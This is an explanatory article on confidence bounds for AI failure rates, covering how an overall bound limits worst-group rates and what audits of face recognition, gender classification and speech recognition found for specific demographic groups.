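# Bounds on the overall failure rate and failure rates in the worst group in AI evaluation

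## Failure rates, groups and what a test set can bound

The failure rate of an AI system is the probability that it gets a case wrong. Evaluators decide what counts as wrong, such as a face-recognition system matching two strangers, a speech recogniser garbling a sentence or a chatbot explaining how to make a poison. They estimate the rate by running the system on a set of test cases and calculating the fraction that fail. This estimate is an average over all the test cases, so a system can have a very low failure rate overall and still fail often for speakers of one language, for people with one skin tone or on one kind of request, if those cases make up a small part of the test.

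Work on this problem includes statistical research on how much a finite test can prove about a rate, audits that count failures in each group, and training methods that aim to improve results for the worst group instead of the average. All of it relies on the same few quantities.

### Rates and shares

The overall failure rate, p, is the probability that a system fails on a case drawn at random from a population, such as all the requests that users will send to a chatbot in a year. A group, g, is any part of the population defined by an attribute, such as the language of the request. Its group share, π_g, is the fraction of all cases that belong to it, and its group failure rate, p_g, is the probability of failure on a case drawn at random from the group. The worst-group failure rate is the largest p_g among the groups considered, so adding a group can raise it but never lower it.

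When the groups do not overlap and together cover the whole population, the rates combine into the overall rate:

p = Σ π_g p_g

A random case falls into group g with probability π_g, and a case in that group fails with probability p_g. The overall failure rate p is therefore the sum of π_g p_g over all the groups. Suppose that 90% of a chatbot's requests are in English, 8% in Spanish and 2% in Swahili, and that the chatbot fails on 0.1%, 0.5% and 5% of them respectively. The three groups contribute 0.09, 0.04 and 0.10 percentage points, so p is 0.23%, while the worst-group rate is 5%. No term can exceed the sum, so p_g is at most p/π_g.

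The formula doesn't hold when groups overlap. A Spanish-speaking minor belongs to both "Spanish" and "under 18", so the sum would count her requests twice. Splitting the population into intersections (Spanish-speaking minors, Spanish-speaking adults and so on) fixes this, but it creates many more groups with fewer cases in each.

### From a count to a bound

A test gives only a count of failures on a finite number of cases, and another draw of cases could give a different count, so evaluators can't observe these rates directly. To make a claim about p, they report an upper confidence bound, which is a number computed from the test results that exceeds the true rate with a stated probability, such as 95%. That probability describes the procedure, meaning that if evaluators repeated the whole test many times with fresh cases, at least 95% of the bounds would hold. A bound of 100% or more is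 vacuous because every possible failure rate falls within it.

The standard calculation goes back to Clopper and Pearson (1934). If each of n independent cases fails with probability p, the number of failures follows the binomial distribution, and the chance of seeing k failures or fewer is

Σ C(n, j) p^j (1 − p)^(n − j), summed over j = 0, 1, ..., k,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of n. This chance shrinks as p grows. Write δ for the risk of error that the evaluators accept, 0.05 for 95% confidence. The Clopper-Pearson upper bound is the largest p for which the chance is still at least δ. Any higher rate would make so good a result too improbable. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, calls this the test set bound and urges machine-learning researchers to report it as a matter of course.

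*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), a paper on language models that grade other models' answers, gives a short proof of the bound. The bound can fall below the true rate only if the observed count was so low that, at the true rate, a count that low or lower had a probability under δ. Such counts occur at most a fraction δ of the time. The bound is the 1 − δ quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k, which software can compute with one call to a standard function. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) uses this form to bound the rate at which a language-model filter misses attacks.

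With no failures at all the formula collapses. The chance of a clean test is (1 − p)^n, and setting it equal to δ gives the upper bound

1 − δ^(1/n).

When a test of n cases finds no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is very nearly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 1/0.05 is 2.996. Hanley and Lippman-Hand published this approximation in 1983 as the "rule of three", for medical studies in which nothing had gone wrong. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied it to series of keyhole operations in which surgeons had reported no major injury to a blood vessel. Those records were compatible with a risk of anywhere from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the size of the series. The approximation is close even for small samples. For 20 patients it gives 15%, and the exact bound is 14%.

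If a system passes 3,000 test cases without a failure, the 3,000th root of 0.05 is 0.999002, so the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.000998, or just under 0.1%. The rule of three gives 3/3,000, which is 0.1%. As a check, a system with a true failure rate of 0.1% would pass all 3,000 cases about 4.97% of the time, just inside the 5% allowed. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that bounding the failure rate at 0.1% takes at least 2,995 cases. (Red-teaming is the practice of attacking a model on purpose to find its failures.) Kaur also calculates the upper bounds for test suites of existing size when no failures occur, which are 0.57% for 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench, and 0.14% for 2,100.

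The upper bound on the failure rate rises quickly as failures occur. In a test of 3,000 cases, it is 0.10% with no failures, 0.16% with one, 0.21% with two and 0.56% with ten, although the observed rate with ten is only 0.33%. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) uses the corresponding lower bound on the probability of success. Certifying 99% reliability at 95% confidence then takes at least 299 trials, all successful. A test designed to allow one failure needs 473 trials.

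Readers comparing published bounds should check whether each is one-sided or two-sided. A two-sided interval allocates half of the permitted error to the lower limit, so its upper limit is higher than a one-sided bound from the same data at the same confidence level. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses two-sided intervals, and its formula gives an upper limit of 0.12% for 3,000 cases without a failure at 95% confidence. *PresenceBench* (2026), which tests how language models adapt to a user's state of mind, also uses two-sided intervals. It reports 13 safety failures in 360 cases, a rate of 3.61%, with an exact interval from 1.94% to 6.10%.

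The most common simpler interval, the observed rate plus or minus two standard errors, breaks down when a test finds no failures, which is the case that safety claims need. The standard error is then zero too, so the interval has no width, and, as Langford points out, a perfect score on a finite test would amount to certainty. The Clopper-Pearson bound is exact, meaning that its coverage is never below the stated level. According to *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013), some regulators insist on exact intervals for this reason, although these intervals tend to be wider than approximate ones.

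### What the bound takes for granted

Langford calls independent draws from the population the "only unverifiable assumption" behind his results. In tests of language models, this assumption is broad, and the results also depend on a fixed model and a reliable judge.

Test cases are not independent when they are variations on each other. Benchmark writers often produce prompts from a small number of templates, and a model that handles one variant will probably handle the others. Kaur applies the usual correction from survey statistics, which divides the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of a family of prompts and ρ is the correlation within it. With ten prompts to a family and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so 3,000 prompts carry about as much information as 1,580 independent prompts. Kaur treats this as a rule of thumb and advises against using the reduced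 number in the Clopper-Pearson formula, which needs a whole number of independent trials. The proper method is to model the dependence statistically.

The choice of unit can change the upper bound by a large factor. In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a study of automated evaluation, zero false admissions over 20 components gave an upper bound of 13.9%, while dividing the same experiment into 54 parts gave 5.4%. The study bases its verdict on the 20 components and reports the 54-part result only as description. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* likewise counts a whole input of about 43,700 events as one trial, all of which the model must read correctly, because errors within an input may be linked. By Kaur's reckoning, an expert who sends a chatbot a hundred probes, each adapted to the last reply, has run one trial.

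Language models usually pick their words partly at random. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found that models failed on some attempts and not on others with the same prompt and settings, so a case is best treated as a prompt together with one sampled answer. Nazeri and colleagues hold a single prompt fixed and bound the failure rate over its possible answers, which is a different quantity from the failure rate over a population of prompts. People confuse the two in practice. Kaur cites the documentation of Anthropic's Claude 2, in which 4 of 328 prompts drew a response worse than a fixed refusal. The testers sampled five answers per prompt, but the published count covers only prompts. It supports an interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt, but readers can't use it to calculate the rate per answer, which is the rate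 users experience.

The bound requires developers to choose the model before they see the test cases and then leave it unchanged. If they patch each failure and rerun the same test until the model passes, zero failures on the final run is very weak evidence that the failure rate is low. This is why evaluators hold out test data. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, for example, generates candidate prompts from one part of the data, certifies and selects on a second, and keeps a third for the final evaluation. An update to the model or its instructions creates a new system, and the old bound does not automatically apply to it.

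An evaluation also needs a judge to decide what counts as a failure. Nazeri and colleagues call this judge a safety oracle, which can be a list of forbidden words, a trained classifier or a human moderator. The bound covers only the failures that the judge flags. If the judge misses half of the real failures, a bound of 0.1% on flagged failures implies a bound of 0.2% on real ones, but evaluators must know the miss rate to calculate this. A stricter judge produces a higher p for the same model, so two failure rates are comparable only if they use the same scoring rule. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* uses the Clopper-Pearson bound to limit how often a language model acting as the judge is wrong.

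Last, the test cases must come from the population that the claim is about. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) reports that all 604 attempts to turn plain-language descriptions into a formal engineering notation eventually succeeded. It claims a failure rate below about 0.5% only for cases drawn from the tested mixture of four language models. Generalizing to real use is harder with safety benchmarks. Kaur compared two of them with 9,089 real user queries and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Ordinary queries are not attacks, and Kaur does not claim that the benchmarks misrepresent attackers. Regardless of these measurements, if all the failures occur on a type of input that users send constantly but the test almost never samples, a test with no failures places no limit on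 the failure rate in use.

### Which groups, and who names them when

A group can consist of people or of requests, and the two require different data. Groups of people share an attribute such as age, sex, skin tone or dialect. To measure failure rates for these groups, testers must know the relevant attribute of the person in each case. They must also know whether the person who matters is the one who typed the request or the one whose photograph or job application the system is judging. Groups of requests share a language, a topic or a kind of potential harm, which testers can usually identify from the case itself. Testers should assign these groups before the system answers, so that a request for a nerve agent recipe belongs to the group "chemical weapons" whether the model refuses or complies. If they assigned cases to harm categories only when harm occurred, every category would have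 a failure rate of 100%.

Evaluators can apply the Clopper-Pearson calculation to a group in the same way as to the whole population, using the group's own cases and failures, provided that they named the group before they saw the results. Choosing groups afterwards can distort the results. If a system fails at exactly 1% in each of twenty groups, and each group has 100 test cases, there is about a 31% chance that at least one group will show four or more failures and look at least four times as bad as it is. The same selection can make a system look better than it is, if its developers report a group that happened to have no failures.

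*Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (Mandap, Hipolito and colleagues, 2026) gives the smallest version of the problem. If an evaluator runs two independent tests, each with a false-alarm rate of α, and reports whichever result looks more striking, the false-alarm rate rises to 1 − (1 − α)², which is 9.75% for α = 5%. For groups named in advance, evaluators can correct for the number of comparisons with simultaneous bounds, which all hold at once with a stated probability. A pattern that someone noticed in a group only after seeing the results is a hypothesis, and the straightforward way to test it is to draw new cases from that group.

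## What a bound on the overall rate implies for one group

An upper confidence bound on the overall failure rate also limits the failure rate of every group, including groups that nobody thought of until after the test. The limit is the overall bound divided by the group's share of cases. It is often too weak to be useful, and it is vacuous when the group's share is no larger than the overall bound, because the limit is then 100% or more.

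### Dividing by the group share

Take any group g and treat all other cases as "the rest", with failure rate p_rest. The overall rate is then

p = π_g p_g + (1 − π_g) p_rest.

The last term can't be negative, so π_g p_g is at most p. Dividing by π_g, and capping the result at 100% because it is a probability, gives

p_g ≤ min(1, p/π_g).

The derivation uses only the group and its complement, so the inequality still holds when groups overlap. Tosh and Hsu (2021), in *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning*, define a group's loss in the same way, as the group's contribution to the average loss divided by the probability that a case belongs to the group. The same divisor appears in guarantees about training. *Multiaccuracy* (2018), on a method for correcting a classifier's errors across many groups, proves a bound on a group's error with the group's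 probability in the denominator.

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) proves the inequality for prediction intervals. A prediction interval is a range that should contain the true outcome with a stated probability, such as a doctor's forecast that a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure by 10 to 15 mmHg. A failure is an outcome outside the range. To ensure at most 5% failures in every group that makes up at least 10% of patients, the doctor can use intervals that fail at most 0.5% of the time overall. These are usually far wider than intervals that fail up to 5% of the time overall.

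Someone who knows only p and π_g can't improve on this limit, because for any values of the two, a possible system attains it. If p is smaller than π_g, this system fails on a fraction p/π_g of the group's cases and on no others, so its overall failure rate is π_g × p/π_g = p. If p is at least π_g, it fails on every case in the group and on a fraction (p − π_g)/(1 − π_g) of the rest, which also gives p overall. For an overall rate of 0.1% and a group share of 1%, the system fails on one in ten of the group's cases and on no others.

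Every system has groups that reach the limit, though they may be of no practical interest. If a system fails on 0.1% of all cases, a group containing all those failures and enough successes to make up 1% of all cases has a failure rate of 10%. A limit that must hold for every possible group of a given size therefore can't be lower than p/π_g. Barber and colleagues prove a similar result for prediction intervals. If a method guarantees its accuracy in every group above a given size, whatever the distribution of the data, its intervals can't be much shorter on average than those produced by simply tightening the overall rate. Evaluators can get a tighter guarantee only by restricting which groups count. For example, Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, consider only groups defined by chosen attributes such as age and race.

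A test of 3,000 cases without a failure bounds the overall rate at 0.1%. The table gives the resulting limit on the failure rate for groups of five sizes. For comparison, the last column gives the 95% upper bound from the group's own cases, if the test contains the expected number of them and none fails.

| Group share | Limit from an overall bound of 0.1% | Expected group cases among 3,000 | Bound from those cases alone |
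|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5% | 600 | 0.5% |
| 5% | 2% | 150 | 2.0% |
| 1% | 10% | 30 | 9.5% |
| 0.2% | 50% | 6 | 39% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 3 | 63% |

### What the limit excludes

An overall bound limits a group's failure rate only if the group's share of the cases is larger than the bound. Otherwise, every case in the group could be a failure. With an overall bound of 0.1%, a group with 1% of the cases can have a failure rate of at most 10%, which is a weak limit. For a group with 20% of the cases, the limit is 0.5%, which may be enough for the evaluators.

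People often make the stronger claim that an overall guarantee never limits a group's failure rate. Syed and Yasaei (2026), in *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, studied heart-monitor alarms in intensive care, most of which are false. Their system silences alarms it classifies as false, and they set its thresholds so that, with 95% confidence, at most 5% of the silenced alarms are genuine. They write that this guarantee "promises nothing about any subpopulation". Among alarms without a usable pulse signal, 16 of the 213 silenced alarms were genuine (7.5%), compared with 180 of 6,133 (2.9%) among alarms with complete signals.

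The claim is right about the small group but wrong about the large one. Alarms without a pulse signal made up about 3.4% of the silenced alarms in the two groups. That is less than 5%, so the guarantee doesn't limit their rate at all. Alarms with complete signals made up the other 96.6%, so the guarantee limits their rate to about 5.2%. Syed and Yasaei also ran the system with an overall limit of 10%. The small group's share was then 4.4%, so the guarantee still didn't limit its rate, and 53 of its 453 silenced alarms (11.7%) were genuine. The large group's limit was about 10.5%, and its observed rate was 7.0%. These counts combine several runs in which the same alarms recur, so they are weaker evidence than their size suggests.

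The guarantee bounds the fraction of silenced alarms that are genuine, so the right divisor is the group's share of silenced alarms. Alarms without a pulse signal were 6% of all the alarms evaluated, and dividing by 6% would give a seemingly informative but invalid limit of 83%.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook on prediction intervals, notes that an average guarantee doesn't prevent intervals from failing too often in one group and too rarely in another. Barber and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose forecasts are right for 95% of patients overall but wrong for every patient under 25. This can happen only if at most 5% of patients are under 25. If 10% are, at least half of the forecasts for them must be right.

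The overall bound also limits how many cases can belong to groups with high failure rates. If the overall rate is at most 0.1%, then non-overlapping groups with failure rates of 10% or more can together make up at most 1% of all cases. The bound doesn't show which groups these are.

Whenever the overall bound is correct, dividing it by each group's share gives limits that are all correct at once, however many groups there are. Evaluators therefore don't need to correct for multiple comparisons, and they can apply the limit to a group they first noticed in the results. They do need to know the group's share. If they take it to be 1% and it is actually 0.5%, the correct limit is 20%, not the 10% they report. The share is usually easier to measure than the failure rate, because counting the requests in Swahili, for example, doesn't require judging the system's answers.

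The limit weakens quickly for intersections of groups. Suppose that 8% of a chatbot's requests are in Spanish, 5% come from minors, and the two attributes are independent. Spanish-speaking minors then send 0.4% of the requests. An overall bound of 0.1% limits the failure rate to 1.25% for Spanish speakers and 2% for minors, but only to 25% for Spanish-speaking minors.

### Why a larger test may not help

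Dividing the formula for the overall rate by π_g shows how far the limit is from the truth:

p/π_g = p_g + ((1 − π_g)/π_g) p_rest.

The limit exceeds the group's true failure rate by the last term, which depends on the group's share of the cases and the system's failure rate on everyone else, but not on the size of the test. If the group makes up 10% of the cases and the system fails on 2% of the rest, the excess is nine times 2%, or 18 percentage points. The limit is then 18% if the system never fails on the group, and 20% if it fails on the group at the same 2% rate as on everyone else.

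Suppose it does fail at 2%. A test of 10,000 cases with 200 failures gives an overall bound of 2.25%, which limits the group's failure rate to 22.5%. A test of a million cases with 20,000 failures lowers these figures to 2.02% and 20.2%. The smaller test would contain about 1,000 cases from the group, with about 20 failures, and the Clopper-Pearson bound from those cases alone is 2.9%. Recording which group each case belongs to therefore lowers the group's bound far more here than running 990,000 further cases.

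A larger test does help when the system almost never fails. With no failures in n cases, the overall bound is about ln(1/δ)/n, where δ is the accepted risk of error. To bring the limit for a group down to a target ε, testers need

n ≈ ln(1/δ)/(π_g ε).

For a group with 1% of the cases, a target of 1% and 95% confidence, this comes to about 30,000 cases without a failure. The alternative is to count only the group's cases in a random sample. That takes 299 group cases without a failure, and a random sample needs about 29,900 cases to include that many. The two approaches need about the same number of cases, which is why the two sets of limits in the table are so close for all but the smallest groups.

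A single failure anywhere among the 30,000 cases raises the pooled limit for the group from 1.0% to 1.6%, even if the failure occurred outside the group. Counting only the group's own cases and failures avoids this but requires a group label for each case. Testers who can deliberately sample from the group need only 299 cases.

### Dilution and the ranking of two systems

An overall failure rate can be misleading about a group because the average dilutes the group's failures, because the test contains too few cases from the group, or because the mix of cases in the test differs from the mix in use. People often treat these causes as one, but each has a different remedy.

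Dilution is a matter of arithmetic and would persist even if evaluators knew every rate exactly. In an invented example, System A fails on 1% of cases in every group. System B fails on half the cases in one group, which makes up 1% of the population, and never fails on anyone else.

| | Overall failure rate | Rate in the 1% group | Limit for that group, p/π_g |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 1% | 1% | 100% |
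| System B | 0.5% | 50% | 50% |

A buyer who compares overall rates will choose System B, whose worst-group failure rate is fifty times that of System A. Dividing each overall rate by the group's share doesn't correct the ranking, because the resulting upper limit is 50% for System B and uninformative for System A. A larger random test would only make the buyer more confident in the choice. With 10,000 random cases and the expected number of failures, the upper bounds on the overall rates are 1.18% for System A and 0.63% for System B. Ten cases from the small group would be much more useful, because System A would pass all ten about 90% of the time and System B about 0.1% of the time.

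The overall rate correctly ranks the two systems by number of failures. In a million requests, System A fails about 10,000 times and System B about 5,000 times, so a buyer who wants the fewest failures, regardless of whom they affect, should choose System B. But System B's failures all occur in one group of 10,000 requests, about half of which fail.

A failure rate of 50% in one group is plausible. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), an evaluation of AI models on clinical questions, reports failure rates of 89.9% on questions about electrocardiograms and close to zero in general surgery and endocrinology. It warns that a model can look acceptable on average while being systematically unsafe in one specialty. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for testing the advice that language models give in industrial plants, describes two systems with the same total score, one that is badly calibrated when the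 evidence is poor and one that tends to pick safe but less useful actions. It recommends publishing the full distribution of failed checks next to the score.

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2019) called dilution by unlabelled groups hidden stratification and found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets. Tosh and Hsu explain how training can produce it. If aggressive lung cancers are rarer than other types, a learning algorithm may reach higher overall accuracy by concentrating its errors on them. According to the 2026 survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, standard leaderboards still rarely report results by group.

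The inequality describes the worst case, and real gaps can be much smaller. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) audited prediction intervals for the course of Alzheimer's disease. The intervals met their target overall but missed too often for the high-risk group in 57 of 68 combinations of group, model and target. With a target of at most 10% misses, the miss rate was 17% for patients with high scores on a scale of dementia severity and 11% for those with low scores on a memory and reasoning test. If a group made up a fifth of the patients, the overall guarantee would have allowed a miss rate of up to 50% in that group.

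### Too few cases from the group

Reporting each group separately avoids dilution, but only if the test contains enough cases from the group. If a group makes up 0.05% of all cases, a random test of 3,000 will include 1.5 cases from it on average, and the chance of including none is 0.9995^3000, or about 22%. If the test includes one case from the group and the system passes it, the 95% upper bound on the group's failure rate is 95%. With two passes, it is 78%. Testers would have to draw about 5,990 random cases to have a 95% chance of including at least one from the group. A report that lists "no failures" for such a group should therefore also give the number of cases tested.

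The precision of a group's measured failure rate depends on the number of cases from that group, not the size of the whole test. Tosh and Hsu prove a bound on the gap between a group's measured and true loss. The bound shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of group members in the sample, so halving it takes about four times as many members. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024) notes that when prediction methods are adjusted separately for each group, splitting the data can leave a small group with too few cases for a stable result.

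Developers can remedy this by collecting more cases from the group or, when that is impossible, by changing what the system does. Syed and Yasaei judge that their group of cases without a pulse signal is too small for its own guarantee. They note that never silencing alarms in that group would have little downside, and call this a policy decision rather than a statistical one.

### A test mix that differs from use

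Even a test with thousands of cases from every group can give the wrong overall failure rate if the groups' shares of the test differ from their shares in use. If the cases within each group are of the same kind in both settings, the overall failure rate in use is Σ w_g p_g, where w_g is a group's share of the cases in use, while the test measures Σ π_g p_g. The chatbot in the earlier example, whose users write mostly in English, fails on 0.23% of their requests. On a benchmark with equal numbers of English, Spanish and Swahili prompts, it would fail on 1.87%, although its failure rate in each language is the same in both settings.

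The limit on a group's failure rate is the overall bound divided by the group's share of the test, not its share of the requests in use. Suppose that Swahili prompts make up 1% of a test and 10% of the requests in use, and that the test gives an overall bound of 0.1%. The limit for Swahili is 0.1%/1%, or 10%. Dividing by 10% instead would give a limit of 1%, which is ten times too low. The overall rate in use can also exceed the bound from the test, by a factor of up to the largest ratio of a group's share in use to its share in the test (w_g/π_g). Here that ratio is ten, so the overall rate in use could be as high as 1%.

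Evaluators can correct for a changed mix by weighting each test case by the ratio of its probability in use to its probability in the test. Bhattacharyya and Barber (2024) point out in *Group-weighted conformal prediction* that one such method requires knowing this ratio. When only the group shares have changed, the ratio is w_g/π_g, the group's share in use divided by its share in the test.

Weighting cannot correct for a group that a test leaves out entirely, because calculating the group's weight would require dividing by zero. Tosh and Hsu note that the groups in their theory are always parts of the population that supplied the data, whereas a new population may contain cases that the old one never did. Zhu, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Accessibility*, measured the effect of such a gap using classifiers that recognise pictures of clothing. They wanted to estimate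 how far the log odds of an error had shifted since calibration, averaged over ordinary pictures and pictures rotated by 20 degrees, and they assumed a cap of 0.5 on the combined size of the two shifts. With labels for ordinary pictures only, the worst-case expected error of the estimate is at least 0.25, however many labels the auditors collect. With 100 labels divided equally between ordinary and rotated pictures, that error was below 0.24 for all three classifiers.

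## What audits of deployed systems found

Auditors have found group failure rates many times higher than the overall rate in systems that companies were selling and police forces were using. They built test sets with enough cases from each group and reported each group's failure rate separately.

### Gender classifiers and speech recognisers

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Because 79.6% and 86.2% of the people in two existing benchmarks had lighter skin, Buolamwini and Gebru assembled 1,270 faces of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, roughly balanced by gender and skin type. Overall accuracy on these faces was 87.9% for IBM, 90% for Megvii's Face++ and 93.7% for Microsoft, according to Biometric Update's *New facial biometric bias study from Buolamwini fans flames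 of controversy*. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

The composition of the test set strongly affected the overall error rates. Darker-skinned women were about a fifth of the 1,270 faces, so an error rate of 34.7% among them adds about 7 percentage points to the overall rate. In IJB-A, an older benchmark, they were 4.4% of the subjects, and the same error rate would add 1.5 points. In *Gender Shades*, the master's thesis that preceded the paper, Buolamwini (2017) calculated that darker-skinned women accounted for 37% to 83% of the errors made by each of four classifiers.

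When Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018, all three companies had released new versions. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points, and the overall error rate by between 5.7 and 8.3. Amazon and Kairos, which were not part of the first audit, had error rates of up to 31% for the same group. This pattern suggests, but doesn't prove, that the first audit prompted the improvements. The three companies could also obtain the test images by then. Current products may perform very differently.

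*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) found a similar gap in speech recognition systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The study tested them on excerpts from recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans, matched across the two groups by the speaker's age and gender and the excerpt's length. The word error rate is the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or inserts, divided by the number of words spoken. Averaged over the five systems, it was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers.

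The average word error rates understate how often a transcript was useless. If an excerpt counts as a failure when its word error rate is at least 50%, more than 20% of the excerpts from Black speakers failed, compared with fewer than 2% of those from white speakers. For the same recordings, the average word error rate was about twice as high for Black speakers as for white speakers, and the failure rate was more than ten times as high.

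### The face search on the Police National Database

British police use retrospective facial recognition to identify people after an incident. An officer submits a picture of an unknown person, such as a still from a security camera, and software compares it with about 19 million photographs of people in custody. Forces run around 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the government's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the system. The software gives each comparison a similarity score and can return only those scoring above a threshold. If the person in the picture isn't in the database, anyone it returns is a false positive and may become a suspect in a crime they had nothing to do with.

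The most detailed public test of this search is *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) by the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute. It covers the Cognitec algorithm that the database uses. The laboratory used photographs of 401 people, which London's Metropolitan Police had collected in 2022 from acting agencies and police cadets. They included selfies, smartphone pictures and custody-style portraits. The laboratory searched for these people among about 180,000 real custody photographs, with about 30,000 from each combination of two genders and three ethnic groups (Asian, Black and White).

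It ran 3,513 searches for people who had a photograph in the database. With no threshold, the correct person came first in 3,510 of them, an accuracy of 99.91%. It also ran 3,914 searches for people whose photographs it had removed, and counted a false positive whenever the software returned anyone above the threshold. The table gives the results at five thresholds.

| Threshold | True matches found | False positives, everyone | White people | Black men | Black women |
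|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 0.4% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 6.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 26.8% | 71.6% |

Black women were 15% of the people tested but accounted for about 55% of the false positives at a threshold of 0.8. The false positive rate for all Black subjects was 5.5%, an average of very different rates for women and men, so reporting by ethnicity alone would have hidden much of this. The test was too small to split the groups much further. People aged 21 to 29 had the highest false positive rate of any age band, at 5.2%, but splitting the 60 Black women into the four age bands would leave only about 15 in each. Another 24 people of mixed or other ethnicity had no separate results.

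The false positive rate for Black women has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, which gives an approximate 95% interval from 5% to 15%. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that the system produces false positives for Black women almost 100 times as often as for White women at certain settings. This matches the rates of 9.9% and 0.1% at the 0.8 setting. But the rate for White women is far less certain in relative terms, because they account for only about 800 of the searches, so 0.1% is about one false positive. Even if all 800 searches were independent, one false positive would be compatible with a true rate of up to 0.6%, which would reduce the ratio to about 17. The test shows a very large gap but can't determine whether the factor is 20 or 100.

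### The same group rates with a different mix of people

The laboratory deliberately tested similar numbers of people from each group, but police searches probably involve a very different mix. The laboratory's report gives arrest counts for England and Wales by ethnicity and gender, which can roughly substitute for that mix. Weighting the group rates at a threshold of 0.8 by these counts gives the following result.

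| Group | Share of arrests | False positive rate | Contribution to the overall rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 69.2% | 0.0% | 0.00 |
| White women | 13.3% | 0.1% | 0.01 |
| Black men | 8.6% | 0.4% | 0.03 |
| Asian men | 7.2% | 5.3% | 0.38 |
| Black women | 1.0% | 9.9% | 0.10 |
| Asian women | 0.7% | 3.0% | 0.02 |

The overall false positive rate falls from 2.7% to about 0.55%, although the algorithm and every group's rate are unchanged. Someone who knew only this overall rate and the 1% share of Black women could use the inequality p_g ≤ p/π_g to show that their false positive rate is at most about 54%. The measured rate is 9.9%. With the laboratory's own mix of groups, the same calculation gives an upper bound of 18%.

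A test that followed the arrest figures would also have given a poor estimate of the failure rate for Black women. About 40 of the 3,914 searches would have been for Black women, and since the laboratory had about ten photographs per person, those searches would have covered about four women.

The laboratory did a similar calculation at a threshold of 0.7. Searches for people not in the database returned at least one candidate 34% of the time with equal numbers from each group, and 13% of the time when the groups were mixed in the same proportions as arrests. The laboratory concluded that the mix of people in the searches can affect the outcome more than the algorithm's bias. This is true of the raw proportions, since Black women fell from 37% of top-ranked candidates with equal numbers to 9% with the arrest mix. But 9% is still about nine times their share of arrests, while White men were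 69% of arrests and 29% of the candidates.

The figure of 0.55% is an illustration, not an estimate of how often police searches go wrong. Each group's false positive rate also depends on how many people from that group are in the database, because most false matches are between people of the same group. The laboratory's database had about 30,000 photographs of each group. If the 19 million photographs in the police database had the same demographic mix as the arrests, about 190,000 would show Black women, roughly six times as many as in the laboratory test, and about 13 million would show White men, more than 400 times as many. At any fixed threshold, this could raise the false positive rate much more for White men than for Black women. Only a test on a database with the real size and mix could measure the gap in actual use.

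The photographs in the test were also mostly sharp and well posed, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, while police often search with stills from security and doorbell cameras. The laboratory notes that image quality can shift the scores enough to require a different threshold.

### How much the audit can rule out

The 3,914 searches used photographs of only 401 people, about ten each, and a person who resembles a stranger in one photograph may well resemble that stranger in others. The standard error for the overall rate of 2.7% is 0.5 percentage points, about twice what 3,914 independent searches would give. The searches therefore provide roughly as much information as 1,000 independent ones.

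Clustering matters most for a group with no failures. At a threshold of 0.85, there were no false positives in about 500 searches for Black men. If those searches were independent, the 95% upper bound on the false positive rate would be 0.6%. But the searches came from only 51 men, and if we count each man once, the upper bound is 5.7%. This is a bound on the fraction of Black men who would get a false match on at least one of their photographs. The average rate per search can't be higher than that fraction, so 5.7% is also a safe, though pessimistic, bound on the rate per search. Both calculations assume the 51 men were a random sample of the Black men police search for, but they were actors and cadets.

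A more basic problem is the laboratory's definition of a fair system. The laboratory considers a system equitable if it performs identically for all groups, if the differences between groups are not statistically significant, or if the differences have no consequences for the people concerned. The second condition treats a lack of evidence for a gap as evidence of no gap. It is easier to meet with a small test, which can detect only very large differences.

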